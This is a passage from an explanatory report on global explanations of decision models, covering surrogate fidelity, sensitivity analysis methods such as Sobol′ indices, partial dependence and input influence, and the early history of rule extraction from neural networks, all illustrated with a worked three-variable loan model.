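# Model-centric explanations of algorithmic decisions: variable importance, rule extraction and sensitivity analysis

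## What a model-centric explanation is

A model-centric explanation describes how a decision-making model works in general, rather than why it gave one person a particular result. A model here is a fixed rule or computation, usually learned from records of past cases, that turns information about a case into an output such as a score or a decision. Lenders, employers, courts and welfare offices use such models. A model-centric explanation is the same for everyone who asks, whether they are an approved applicant, a refused applicant or a regulator.

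The term comes from the legal scholar Lilian Edwards and the technology policy researcher Michael Veale. In *Slave to the Algorithm*, Edwards and Veale (2017) asked whether a right to an explanation in European data protection law would do much for people whom an algorithm had treated badly. To answer this, they sorted the possible explanations into two categories. A model-centric explanation gives "one set of information to everyone". A subject-centric explanation starts from one real or made-up input record, such as an applicant's file, and focuses on that record and ones like it. It might show which changes to the file would have reversed the decision, or which past cases most resemble it.

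In a follow-up article, Edwards and Veale (2018), in *Enslaving the Algorithm*, wrote "model-based" and "subject-based" for the same division. Computer scientists mostly say "global" and "local". Edwards and Veale avoided "global" in 2017 because they expected it to confuse readers from other disciplines, although the word slipped back into the name of one item on their list of what a model-centric explanation could include:

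- *setup information*: the intentions behind the model, the family it belongs to (a neural network, say) and the settings its builders chose before training;
- *training metadata*: a summary of the data from which the model learned, where those data came from, and what the model predicts;
- *performance metrics*: how well the model predicts cases it has not met before, with separate figures for important subgroups;
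- *estimated global logics*: simplified and averaged accounts, in a form people can understand, of how the model turns inputs into outputs;
- *process information*: how the builders trained and tested the model and screened it for undesirable properties.

A lender could disclose all the setup, training, performance and process information, and an applicant might still not know how the model weighs a job against savings. Only the estimated global logics address that, and the rest of this report covers them. Edwards and Veale named three ways to produce them: variable importance scores, rule extraction and sensitivity analysis. They also noted that such logics "by definition are not complete", since a complete one could replace the model.

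General methods describe a model's average behaviour across a dataset, according to *Methods Overview*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning. The average depends on who is in the dataset, so the same lending model can yield one general explanation for students and a different one for pensioners.

### Black boxes and their imitations

A model's variables are its inputs, such as income, age and years in the current job. Some models use only a few. Edwards and Veale note that LinkedIn has claimed to hold more than 100,000 variables on every user. Many of these are likely to be traces of behaviour, such as how long somebody takes to click, rather than anything with an everyday name. The number of variables matters because a model can, in principle, treat every combination of their values differently. Three yes/no variables allow 8 combinations, ten allow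 1,024, and thirty allow more than a billion.

A black box is a model whose workings people cannot follow. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin writes in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that this can be because the function is too complicated for any human to comprehend or because somebody owns it and keeps it secret. Publishing a secret model would not make it less complicated. One prediction by a neural network can involve millions of multiplications, and nobody could learn much from a printout of them. An interpretable model, by contrast, is simple enough for a person to read and apply by hand, like a points table or a short list of rules.

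One way to explain a black box is to train a second, simpler model, usually called a surrogate, to imitate it, and then show people the surrogate. The surrogate learns from the black box's outputs, not from what happened to the borrowers or patients. A common choice is a small decision tree, a chart of questions that ends in a decision. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), the attraction is that a user can reason directly with the surrogate instead of querying the original. Rudin observes that when people in the field speak of an "explanation", they most often mean a separate model of this sort.

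A surrogate's fidelity is the share of cases in which it gives the same output as the model it imitates. Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1995) measured the fidelity of a tree extracted from a neural network separately from its accuracy, the percentage of test cases it classified correctly. A surrogate that reproduces every output of a black box, including its mistakes, has perfect fidelity but only the same accuracy as the original. *ReasonX* (2026) reports a tree three questions deep that agreed with a much larger model, built from many trees, on 92.1% of test cases. A deeper tree would have agreed more often, but its rules would have been longer.

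A figure like 92.1% covers only the cases tested. Agreement on every possible input is a much stronger property, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* points out that the difficulty of enforcing it depends heavily on the types of model involved. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) calls matching outputs "external fidelity" and warns that it does not guarantee a matching decision process.

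Rudin gives the example of a model that uses age and criminal record, but not race, to predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Age and criminal record both correlate with race in the American data she has worked with, so a surrogate could reproduce most of the model's predictions with a rule about race. A defendant who read that rule would wrongly believe that the model had used race. High fidelity therefore shows that a surrogate matches a model's outputs, but it is only weak evidence of how the model produced them.

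Explanation methods differ in the access to the model they need. Decompositional methods use the model's internal parts, such as the weights in a neural network or the branches of a tree. With pedagogical methods, the analyst submits inputs, records the outputs and infers the logic from the pairs, without examining the model's internals. *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020) credits this division to a 1995 article by Andrews and others, and also lists "eclectic" methods that combine the two. Craven and Shavlik used the pedagogical approach. They only queried their network, so the same procedure could in principle work on any other opaque model.

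Pedagogical methods appealed to Edwards and Veale partly for legal reasons. Because these methods query a model rather than open it, they don't require knowledge of its structure, which a firm may guard as a trade secret. An outsider needs only a way to submit inputs, and might build an explanation even without the firm's approval. *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* also mentions the technical advantage that the model will label any combination of inputs, including combinations that never occurred in its training data. But the analyst learns only about the inputs submitted. When there are a billion possible cases, someone has to choose which ones to try, and a different choice can lead to a different explanation.

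### Who wants a general explanation

Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) write in *Managing explanations*, a paper from the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements, that a financial supervisor is unlikely to trust a model's results if nobody can understand them. They list faults that might otherwise go unnoticed, including unlawful discrimination against customers and systematic underpricing of risk by insurers. These faults concern how a model treats whole groups, so someone reading one customer's file would probably miss them.

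Banks and insurers have the same need themselves, because they often buy models from other companies. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority in which half of the responding firms said they only partly understood the AI technologies they used, because they relied on outside suppliers. The most widely used explanation methods in the survey were variable importance scores and SHAP, a technique based on Shapley values, which divide a total among the variables that contributed to it. Under American guidance from 2011, banks might have to rely more on sensitivity analysis when they could not see inside a supplier's model.

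Developers want to find mistakes. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) gives their typical question as "Is the system working as intended?", and *Methods Overview* recommends general methods for debugging because they describe average behaviour. Rudin recalls a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, the competing algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The team made much larger gains when it could interpret the results, see what was wrong with the data and process them again. The team's best models were interpretable, so the project shows the value of seeing a model's logic, but not how useful an estimate of that logic would have been.

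The public has an interest as well, at least where a government runs the model. Rotterdam used a model to score welfare recipients for risk of fraud. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative journalism group, obtained the model, its source code and its training data, and could trace which personal data the city fed in and how the model processed them. The journalists found that it gave higher risk scores to parents, young people, women, and people with roommates, too little money or substance abuse problems. They had asked dozens of cities, and only Rotterdam gave them this much. Even so, according to The Markup's *It takes a small miracle to learn basic facts about government algorithms* (2023), Rotterdam released the training data by accident, in the source code of some charts, and the public got a full picture of the system only six years after its introduction in 2017.

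The people a model makes decisions about may not want a general explanation. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues assign general explanations mainly to developers, validators and regulators, and explanations of single outputs to customers. *Explaining Explanations in AI* gives two questions that a person affected by a decision might ask. "What could I do differently to get a favourable outcome next time?" is about that person's own case. "Am I being treated fairly?" is harder to classify, because the answer depends on how the model treats everybody else.

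Some direct evidence comes from *Information That Matters* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2024), an interview study of 24 people with little technical knowledge, including job-seekers, employment counsellors, retired people and care workers. Half heard about an Austrian system, never put into use, for predicting job-seekers' chances of finding work. The other half heard about a wristband that detects falls. Each participant could question the researcher for half an hour before voting on whether to adopt the system.

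Participants asked 31 questions about which variables a system used, how it weighed them and why its makers had included them. Of these, 28 concerned the employment system, and participants asked most of them before the researchers handed out a list of sample questions. Only six questions in the study were about how a system would handle a particular case. The study's design encouraged this focus on the general model, since participants were voting on a policy and neither system had made a decision about them. Someone who has been refused may care more about their own case, and Edwards and Veale expected individuals to need more than a model-centric explanation for most purposes. But the interviews make it hard to argue that only experts care how a model works in general.

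### A loan model with three variables

The techniques are easiest to compare on a model whose true logic is in full view. Imagine a lender that puts three yes/no questions to every applicant: do you have a steady job (J), do you have savings (S), and have you moved house in the past year (M)? If the applicant is settled, meaning that they have not moved, the lender approves the loan when they have a steady job and ignores their savings. If the applicant has moved recently, the lender approves the loan when they have savings and ignores the job. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the model fits on one line:

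decision = (1 − M) × J + M × S

A result of 1 means approval and 0 means refusal. Three yes/no variables allow eight types of applicant.

| Row | Steady job (J) | Savings (S) | Moved in the past year (M) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no | refuse |
| 2 | no | yes | no | refuse |
| 3 | yes | no | no | approve |
| 4 | yes | yes | no | approve |
| 5 | no | no | yes | refuse |
| 6 | no | yes | yes | approve |
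| 7 | yes | no | yes | refuse |
| 8 | yes | yes | yes | approve |

To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that all eight types are equally common. Each then accounts for one applicant in eight, and the lender approves half of all applications. This assumption ignores patterns among real applicants, such as people with steady jobs being more likely to have savings.

The model is small, but it contains an interaction, meaning that the effect of one variable depends on the value of another. Rows 1 and 3 differ only in the job, and the job turns a refusal into an approval. Rows 5 and 7 also differ only in the job, but the lender refuses both. Whether a steady job gets an applicant the loan therefore depends on the move. Interactions are common in models learned from data, and a general explanation that gives each variable a single line or number has no obvious place for them.

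The table is a complete account of this lender, so nobody needs help to understand it. If the table were inaccessible or had a billion rows, several methods could help. Sensitivity analysis measures how much the decision changes when J, S or M changes, alone or together with the others. Rule extraction is the search for a short list of if-then rules, or a small tree, that gives the lender's decision in as many of the eight rows as possible. Variable importance scores give J, S and M one number each for how heavily the model or its accuracy depends on them. Shapley values divide a total, such as the model's accuracy, among J, S and M by averaging what each one contributes over all six orders in which the three can be added.

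## Sensitivity analysis, from engineering models in the 1970s to decision models

Scientists and engineers developed sensitivity analysis to study simulations, decades before anyone used it to explain decisions about people. A simulation of a chemical reaction or an insect outbreak depends on quantities that nobody knows exactly. A modeller who can measure only a few of them more carefully wants to know which ones affect the result most.

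In *An annotated timeline of sensitivity analysis*, Tarantola, Ferretti and colleagues (2024) trace sensitivity analysis to 1905, when the statistician Karl Pearson proposed a measure of non-linear association, and to Ronald Fisher's work on the design of experiments in the 1920s and 1930s. Computers later let researchers experiment on a model instead of in the laboratory or field. *Study of the Sensitivity of Coupled Reaction Systems to Uncertainties* (Cukier, Fortuin and colleagues, 1973) introduced what is now known as the Fourier amplitude sensitivity test, a method for studying chemical reactions whose rates were uncertain. The analyst makes each input oscillate at its own frequency, and the strength of each frequency in the output shows how much that input contributes. Tarantola and colleagues cite a 2011 study of credit scoring models as one of the later uses of the test.

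Analysts vary a reaction rate in a simulation because nobody knows its true value, whereas an input to a loan model, such as whether an applicant has savings, is known to the lender and varies because applicants differ. The same mathematics applies, but the analyst of a loan model has to describe a population of applicants rather than uncertainty about a fixed value.

### Changing one variable at a time

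The simplest method is to pick a starting case, change one variable, record the output, restore the variable and move on to the next. Suppose an analyst tries this on the three-variable lender, starting from row 1 of its table: no steady job, no savings, no recent move. Adding a job turns the refusal into an approval, but adding only savings or only a move changes nothing, so the analyst concludes that only the job matters. Starting from row 5, an applicant who has moved recently and has neither a job nor savings, the analyst would conclude that only savings matter.

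The variables interact, so none of the eight possible starting rows reveals the effects of all three. Savings never affect the decision for a settled applicant, and a job never affects it for a recent mover. Kozlova and Yeomans (2026) point out in *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* that variables interact even in a simple multiplication: when revenue is quantity times price, the effect of a higher price depends on how much the firm sells.

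One-at-a-time analysis also leaves most cases untried. With ten yes/no variables, it covers 11 of the 1,024 combinations. For variables measured on a scale, *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* gives a geometric version of the argument. If all possible inputs form a cube with the starting case at the centre, changing one variable at a time never leads outside the largest ball that fits in the cube. With three variables the ball fills about half of the cube, but with ten it fills only 0.25%, and the analysis covers just a few straight lines within it.

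Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2019), in *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false*, examined how often researchers rely on this method. They searched for journal articles from 2012 to 2017 on models, uncertainty and sensitivity analysis, and took the twenty most cited in each of 19 fields, which left 280 after they removed duplicates and unsuitable papers. In 34% of these, the researchers changed one variable at a time. In 41%, they used a global method, which varies all inputs together over their full ranges. The remaining 25% had no sensitivity analysis or did not make clear what kind it was.

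Changing one variable at a time is adequate if the model is linear, meaning that each extra unit of an input adds the same amount to the output whatever the other inputs are. Saltelli and colleagues could confirm that the model was linear in only 7% of the papers. It was clearly nonlinear in 61%, and they could not tell in the other 32%. They put the share of inadequate analyses at 42% in their summary, but at between just over 20% and 65% in their conclusion, where the low figure assumes that every model of unclear type was linear. They sampled highly cited papers, so they suspect that ordinary practice is worse. Economics and finance, the field closest to lending, supplied only 18 papers, of which eight used one-at-a-time analysis and five a global method.

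Researchers in finance do not seem to have changed their habits much since. Kozlova and Yeomans reviewed 131 articles on real options, a way of valuing the freedom to delay or alter an investment. One-at-a-time analysis appeared in 66% of them and a global method in only four articles, although all 131 mentioned sensitivity analysis in their title, abstract or keywords.

The method is popular partly because people need no statistical training to see that when only one input moves, any change in the output must come from it. Saltelli and colleagues also suggest that some model owners avoid a global analysis because it can reveal a range of results so wide that they would rather not publish it. The simple method is good enough for some decision models. A points table that adds 20 points for a steady job does so for every applicant, so the method finds the same effect on the score whichever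 applicant it starts from. The effect on the decision may still differ between applicants. If the lender approves everyone above 100 points, the 20 points can change the decision only for those close to the cut-off.

Morris (1991), in *Factorial Sampling Plans for Preliminary Computational Experiments*, proposed repeating the one-at-a-time analysis from many randomly chosen starting cases, a fix that requires little computation. Each step yields an "elementary effect", the change in the output divided by the size of the step. According to *Sampling Designs*, in the documentation for the software package pyDOE3, the mean of a variable's elementary effects indicates its overall influence, and their standard deviation indicates nonlinearity and interactions. With N starting cases and D variables, the procedure takes N × (D + 1) model runs.

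In the loan model, a steady job has an effect of 1 on settled applicants and 0 on movers, which gives a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. A recent move has an effect of +1 on applicants who have savings but no job, −1 on those with a job but no savings, and 0 on everyone else. Its mean is 0, but its standard deviation is about 0.71, the largest of the three variables. An analyst needs both figures to see that a move matters a great deal, in opposite directions for different people, because the mean alone would lead them to discard it. Morris meant the method for preliminary work, and analysts mostly use it to decide which variables deserve a closer, more computationally demanding study.

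### Splitting the variance

The Russian mathematician Ilya Sobol′ found a more exact way to separate a variable's effect on its own from its effect in combination with other variables. He published it in Russian in 1990 and in English in 1993, and set out the full theory in *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates* (2001).

The method starts from the variance of the output, the average squared distance from its mean. The lender approves half of the applicants, so the mean decision is 0.5. Every decision, 0 or 1, lies 0.5 away from that, and the variance is 0.5² = 0.25. Sobol′ proved that any model with independent inputs splits in exactly one way into a constant, a term for each variable, a term for each pair, and so on up to a term for all the variables together, provided that each term averages to zero over any variable in it. Let j,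 s and m stand for J − ½, S − ½ and M − ½, so that each is either +½ or −½. The loan model then becomes

decision = ½ + ½j + ½s − jm + sm

The variances of the terms add up to the variance of the output, which here is 0.25. Each of the four terms after the constant has a variance of 0.0625, so each accounts for a quarter of the variation in decisions. These terms are the job alone, savings alone, the interaction of job and move, and the interaction of savings and move, and there is no term for the move alone.

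Two indices summarise this for each variable. Write f for the model's output, E for an average and Var for a variance. The first-order index of a variable X is

Var(E[f | X]) / Var(f)

E[f | X] is the average output among cases that share a value of X. The lender approves 75% of applicants with a steady job and 25% of those without one. These averages each lie 0.25 from the overall mean of 0.5, so their variance is 0.0625. Dividing this by the output's total variance, 0.25, gives the job an index of 0.25. Savings have the same index. The lender approves 50% of both movers and settled applicants, so the index for moving is 0.

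The total index of X is

E[Var(f | all variables except X)] / Var(f)

To calculate the total index of X, the analyst fixes everything except X and measures how much the output still varies. For the move, the analyst fixes the job and the savings. If an applicant has both or neither, a move doesn't change the decision and the variance is 0. If the applicant has exactly one, a move reverses the decision and the variance is 0.25. Each situation covers half of the applicants, so the average variance is 0.125. Dividing this by the output's total variance of 0.25 gives a total index of 0.5. The job and the savings also have total indices of 0.5.

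| | Steady job | Savings | Recent move |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order index | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Total index | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The move is irrelevant by its first-order index but matters as much as the other two variables by its total index. The total indices add up to 1.5 rather than 1 because each interaction counts once for every variable involved in it. The first-order indices add up to only 0.5, and Sobol′ warns that when this sum is much less than 1, ranking variables by their first-order indices is not enough.

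A lender that ignored the warning might drop the question about moving from its form and treat everybody as settled. The applicants in rows 6 and 7, a quarter of the total, would then get the opposite decision. The total index is the safer guide to which questions can be dropped. Sobol′ proved that if an analyst fixes a variable at a randomly chosen value, there is at least an even chance that the resulting error, as a share of the output's variance, stays below three times the variable's total index. An index of 0.01 would therefore be good grounds for removing a question.

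Most models are too large for anyone to list every case, so analysts estimate the indices by sampling. Lo Piano, Puy and colleagues (2022), in *sensobol*, describe a standard procedure:

1. Draw N random cases and call the list A. Draw another N and call it B.
2. For each variable, make a copy of A in which that variable's column comes from B.
3. Run the model on A, on B and on every copy. With k variables this takes N × (k + 2) runs.
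4. For a total index, compare the output for each case in A with the output for the same row of the variable's copy. Square the differences, average them, halve the result and divide by the variance of the output.
5. For a first-order index, subtract the output for each row of A from the output for the same row of the copy, and multiply by the output for that row of B. Average these products and divide by the variance.

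The fifth step works because a row in the copy and the same row in B share only one value, that of the variable under study. If their outputs tend to rise and fall together, that variable must be the reason. The fourth step is particularly simple for a yes/no decision, since the squared difference is 1 if the decision flips and 0 if it does not. Redrawing the answer about moving changes it half of the time, and the change flips the decision for half of the applicants, so a quarter of the decisions flip. Half of 0.25, divided by the variance, which is also 0.25, is 0.5 again.

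For ten variables and lists of 1,000 cases, the procedure takes 12,000 model runs. That many runs can take a long time with a climate simulation, but not with a credit model that scores an applicant in milliseconds. The complete breakdown still requires a lot of computation because it has 1,023 terms for ten variables, so analysts usually calculate only the two indices and perhaps the terms for a few pairs of variables. Lo Piano and colleagues add that variance is not always a good measure of spread, for instance when a few extreme outputs dominate.

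Kozlova and Yeomans describe Monte Carlo filtering, an alternative for outputs that fall into two classes. The analyst runs the model on random cases, separates the successes from the failures, and compares the inputs of the two groups. Among approved loan applicants, 75% have a steady job, compared with 25% of those refused, and the figures for savings are the same. But half of each group has moved recently, so filtering one variable at a time misses the effect of a recent move, as the first-order index does.

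### Curves for a population and for each person in it

A Sobol′ index gives the strength of a variable's influence but not its direction or shape. An applicant would probably want to know whether more savings help or hurt, and whether they stop making a difference above some level. The most common way to show this for learned models is a partial dependence plot, which the statistician Jerome Friedman introduced in *Greedy Function Approximation* (2001).

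To draw the plot for income, the analyst takes a set of real records, sets everyone's income to 10,000, runs the model on all of them and averages the outputs. The analyst then repeats this at 20,000, 30,000 and so on, and joins the averages into a curve. In the loan model, the approval rate is 25% when nobody has a steady job and 75% when everybody does. It is 50% whether everybody or nobody has recently moved, so the curve for the move is flat. When the inputs are independent, the first-order index equals the variance of this curve divided by the variance of the output, so the plot and the index both miss the effect of the move.

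*Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2015) addresses this problem by drawing a separate curve for each person instead of averaging. In its artificial example, the output rises with one variable when a second variable is positive, and falls equally steeply when the second is negative. The partial dependence curve is nearly flat, as if the first variable had no influence, but the individual curves cross in an X. Similarly, in the loan model, when the answer about moving changes from no to yes, the curve rises for the quarter of applicants who have savings but no job, falls for the quarter who have a job but no savings, and stays level for the other half.

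The set of all individual curves is still a model-centric explanation, since everyone can look at the same chart. A single curve is about one person, and in 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union suggested information of that kind as a possible way to explain a credit assessment. With thousands of records the chart becomes hard to read, and it doesn't show why some curves rise and others fall. To look for the reason, the analyst might colour the curves by a second variable, but has to guess which one to use.

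Partial dependence and individual curves also share the weakness of using impossible cases. To draw a curve for years in the current job, the analyst assigns values such as 30 years to every applicant, including 20-year-olds. A learned model's outputs for such cases are close to arbitrary, because nothing in the training data constrained them, yet partial dependence includes them in its average.

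Daniel Apley and Jingyu Zhu designed accumulated local effects to avoid this, in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (2020). The analyst divides the variable's range into short intervals. For the interval from 9 to 10 years in the job, the analyst takes only the people who fall within it, runs the model on each of them twice, once with 9 years and once with 10, and averages the differences in output. Adding up these averages from the lowest interval to the highest gives the curve. No one's value changes by more than the width of one interval, so the model is never run on a 20-year-old with 30 years of service.

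Different parts of the curve come from different people, so the curve does not describe what would happen to any one applicant over the whole range. The method also still averages, so for the move in the loan model, the rises and falls cancel out as before and the accumulated curve is flat. Apley and Zhu's method handles correlated variables, but an analyst who suspects an interaction needs its two-variable version or the individual curves.

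### The move to decision models

Paulo Cortez and Mark Embrechts brought much of this together for learned models in *Using Sensitivity Analysis and Visualization Techniques to Open Black Box Data Mining Models* (2013). The simplest method they considered holds every variable but one at its average and moves that one through its range. This makes little sense for the loan model, where the average value for employment is halfway between having a job and not having one. Another of their methods replaces the average case with a sample of real records, much as partial dependence does, and others vary several variables at once. They measured a variable's importance by how widely the model's responses spread, using four measures of spread.

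They tested the methods on ten artificial datasets, five with a number to predict and five with a category, and trained neural networks, support vector machines, random forests and decision trees on each. Researchers know which variables matter in artificial data, so they can check importance scores against the truth. They then applied the methods to four real datasets, including one from a bank's telephone marketing campaign. Nobody knew the correct importances for the real data, so these tests could show what the charts looked like but not whether they were right.

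Anupam Datta, Shayak Sen and Yair Zick were more directly concerned with decisions about people. In *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* (2016) they gave the example of a moving company that uses software to choose whom to hire. The software takes in each candidate's gender and ability to lift heavy weights, and the two are correlated. An outsider who saw only that the company hired mostly men could not tell which of them the software relied on. To find out, Datta and colleagues proposed to break the correlation on purpose. The analyst replaces each candidate's gender with a random draw from all candidates, leaves the other variables alone, and runs the software again. If Q is some quantity of interest, the influence of a variable X is

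Q(with the real values of X) − Q(with random values of X)

Q can be one person's chance of a good outcome, the share of a group that succeeds, or the gap between two groups. Measuring the gap is useful for investigating discrimination, because it can show which variables widen the gap between men and women. The results depend heavily on the choice of Q. If Q is the lender's overall approval rate, all three variables in the loan model have zero influence, because the rate stays at 50% whichever one the analyst randomises. If Q is the share of applicants whose decision flips, each variable scores 25%. Doubling that figure gives the Sobol′ total index of 0.5, so for this lender the two methods differ only in scale.

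Randomising one variable can also miss real influence. If a lender approves anyone with a high income or a large house, changing either one alone makes no difference to the decision for an applicant who has both. Datta and colleagues therefore also measured the influence of sets of variables and how much each variable adds to a set, and used Shapley values to combine these results into one number.

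In their experiments, they trained standard classifiers to predict high incomes from American census data and arrests from a survey of young people. They concluded that, in the cases they considered, their measures gave better explanations than measures of association, and that sampling made the calculations practical. They based the comparison on their own reading of examples. It supports the claim that the method can distinguish a classifier's use of a variable from mere correlation with it, but it doesn't show that an applicant or a judge would understand the result.

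*Position Paper* (2023) argues for bridging the gap between sensitivity analysis and machine learning. It says that interpreting a learned model is a form of sensitivity analysis, and that techniques from environmental modelling and engineering that machine learning had not yet adopted would work there too. Researchers have since borrowed some of these techniques. *Sensitivity analysis of image classification models using generalized polynomial chaos* (2025) fits a polynomial surrogate to an image classifier and calculates Sobol′ indices from the surrogate's coefficients. This is fast, but the indices describe the surrogate, so their accuracy depends on how closely it approximates the classifier.

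Razavi, Panigrahi and Abbasnezhad (2026) present a method called X-VARS in *Ilya M. Sobol’ (1926–2025)*, a conference tribute to the late mathematician. X-VARS compares pairs of cases at different distances from each other and can show, for example, that a model's output is erratic over small changes in a variable but steady over large ones. They report that it needs much less computation than SHAP and gives more information about interactions. Their short abstract contains no figures, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge.

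### Other populations and impossible applicants

All the results for the loan model so far assume that half of the applicants have moved recently and that jobs and savings are unrelated. In the table below, the lender's rule stays the same and only the applicants change. In the second population, one applicant in ten has moved. In the third, half have moved, but 80% of applicants have either both a job and savings or neither.

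| Population | Index | Steady job | Savings | Recent move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half moved, job and savings unrelated | first-order | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| | total | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One in ten moved, job and savings unrelated | first-order | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0 |
| | total | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Half moved, job and savings go together for 80% | first-order | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0 |
| | total | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.20 |

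In the second population, savings appear to have almost no influence because few applicants are recent movers, the only group for whom savings matter. A recent mover who read that savings had a first-order index of 0.01 would be badly misled, since savings alone determine the decision for movers. The index is correct for the population as a whole, but a lender that serves two very different groups would do better to publish separate figures for each.

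Ranges have a similar effect on variables measured on a scale. If an analyst varies income by 10% and age across a whole adult lifetime, age will probably look more important, whatever the model. Using the same percentage for every variable does not solve the problem because, as Kozlova and Yeomans note, equal percentages rarely reflect realistic situations. Analysts can also abuse their freedom to choose ranges. Saltelli and colleagues describe modellers who adjust the uncertainty of their inputs until the output falls where they want it, and a lender could make an embarrassing variable look unimportant by testing it over a narrow range. An index published without its ranges and population is therefore difficult to check.

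In the third population, the inputs depend on each other. People with jobs tend to have savings, so the average decision for job-holders reflects both. The first-order indices therefore add up to 1.28 and can't be shares of a whole. For the job and for savings, the first-order index is also larger than the total index, which is impossible when inputs are independent. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) explains that with dependent inputs, the decomposition behind the indices is no longer unique, and an index loses its meaning as a percentage of variance explained. Facts about real people are rarely independent, and *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (2025) lists Sobol′ indices among the methods that require independent inputs.

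The total index holds up better with dependent inputs. *Quantifying model prediction sensitivity to model-form uncertainty* (2025) relies on a second interpretation that remains valid for them, in which the index is the share of the output's variance left unexplained by the best possible approximation that omits the variable. The move's index of 0.20 means that somebody who knew only an applicant's job and savings could account for 80% of the variance in decisions. Correlation typically shrinks total indices, because the other variables carry some of the missing information. A low value may therefore mean either that the model hardly uses a variable or that it uses the variable heavily but could have obtained the same information from others. The difference matters a great deal to somebody investigating discrimination.

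Other recent work replaces the variance decomposition. *A new kernel-based approach for the global sensitivity analysis of models* (2026) builds first-order and total indices on a general measure of statistical dependence, which allows for correlated inputs. Shapley effects divide the variance into shares that always add up to 1.

*Learning Global Sensitivity Indices from Observational Data* (2026) addresses the case where an analyst has records of inputs and outputs but cannot run new cases. The method fits a surrogate model to the records and measures how much the surrogate's average response varies with each variable. In one test with dependent inputs, three different surrogates all gave negligible values to the two variables that had no direct effect and identified the two that did. The values can slightly exceed 1, so they help distinguish active variables from inactive ones but cannot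 be read as percentages. The approach would suit an outsider who had obtained a lender's past decisions. However, any errors in the surrogate would carry over to the result, and with real decisions there is no known answer to check it against.

Bachoc, Gamboa and colleagues (2018), in *Entropic Variable Projection for Model Explainability and Interretability*, object to using any artificial cases. They argue that increasing one variable while holding the rest fixed still ignores correlations and may create records unlike any the model has been given. They instead keep the real records and change how much each one counts. To study income, the analyst gives more weight to people with high incomes until the average income reaches a chosen level, while changing the weights as little as possible overall. The analyst then recalculates the share of approvals or the error rate. The method is fast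 even on large datasets because it uses outputs the model has already produced.

Suppose an analyst uses this method to raise the proportion of loan applicants with steady jobs from 50% to 60%. If jobs and savings are unrelated, the approval rate rises from 50% to 55%. If 80% of applicants have both or neither, it rises to 58%, because the added job-holders are also more likely to have savings. The lender's rule gives a job the same weight in both populations. An analyst who wants to know how the rule itself treats a job has to separate it from savings, as Datta and colleagues separated gender from strength, and accept that some test cases match no real person. Testing only real people instead measures how approvals would change if the lender attracted more applicants of the kind who have jobs.

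## Rule extraction, from neural networks in the late 1980s to today's models

An if-then rule, such as "approve if the applicant has moved recently and has savings", can express an interaction that a single curve or index misses. Programs that gave expert advice in the 1970s applied such rules. MYCIN, a Stanford University program that advised doctors on infections, contained several hundred of them, and a doctor who doubted its advice could ask to see the rules behind it. Neural networks, which became popular in the late 1980s, learn from examples and store the result as numerical weights on many connections, so a doctor who wanted the reasons for a network's output had only those numbers to look at.

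In 1988 Stephen Gallant proposed "connectionist expert systems", in which a neural network replaced the handwritten rules. Gallant added a routine that explained the system's inferences by producing if-then rules from a simple network. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, traces the field to this routine, and El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, also date the first method to 1988. They reviewed 89 papers, many from the 1990s. Research then declined, possibly because researchers lost interest in neural networks, but has recovered in recent years. Most of the methods in the review are better suited to shallow networks, which have few layers between input and output, than to today's deep ones.

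### Sorting the methods and judging the rules

Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, warned that neural networks might not realise their full potential without some ability to explain their outputs. They classified extraction methods by the form of the rules, the access the method needs to the network, how far it depends on a particular kind of network or training, the quality of the rules and the computing effort. Later surveys mostly followed this classification.

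Decompositional and pedagogical methods differ in the access they need to the network. A decompositional method derives rules for each of the network's units, its small processing elements, and then combines them into rules that link inputs to outputs. Andrews and colleagues called a method eclectic if it used knowledge of the network's structure or weights "to complement a symbolic learning algorithm", as quoted in *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (2018). Tickle, Andrews and colleagues later extended the scheme in *Truth will come to light* (1998). According to Zhou, they added a "compositional" category, mainly for methods that extract state machines from networks that process sequences.

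Andrews and colleagues proposed judging the rules by their accuracy, fidelity, consistency and comprehensibility. Rules are consistent if those extracted after separate training sessions classify the test cases in the same way. Their comprehensibility depends on the number of rules and the number of conditions in each.

El Mekkaoui and colleagues also list completeness, the share of cases to which at least one rule applies. Comprehensibility is measured only by a count, so a method can score well on it without anyone having tried to read the rules. Two sets of rules are consistent if they give the same answers, even if they mention different variables.

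### Reading rules from the weights

A unit in a neural network multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and switches on if the total exceeds a threshold. The obvious way to turn a unit into rules is to look for every set of inputs whose combined weights exceed the threshold. But each additional input doubles the number of possible sets. Kazumi Saito and Ryohei Nakano, who tried this approach in 1988, limited each rule to four conditions and still obtained more than 400 rules for one of their network's 23 outputs.

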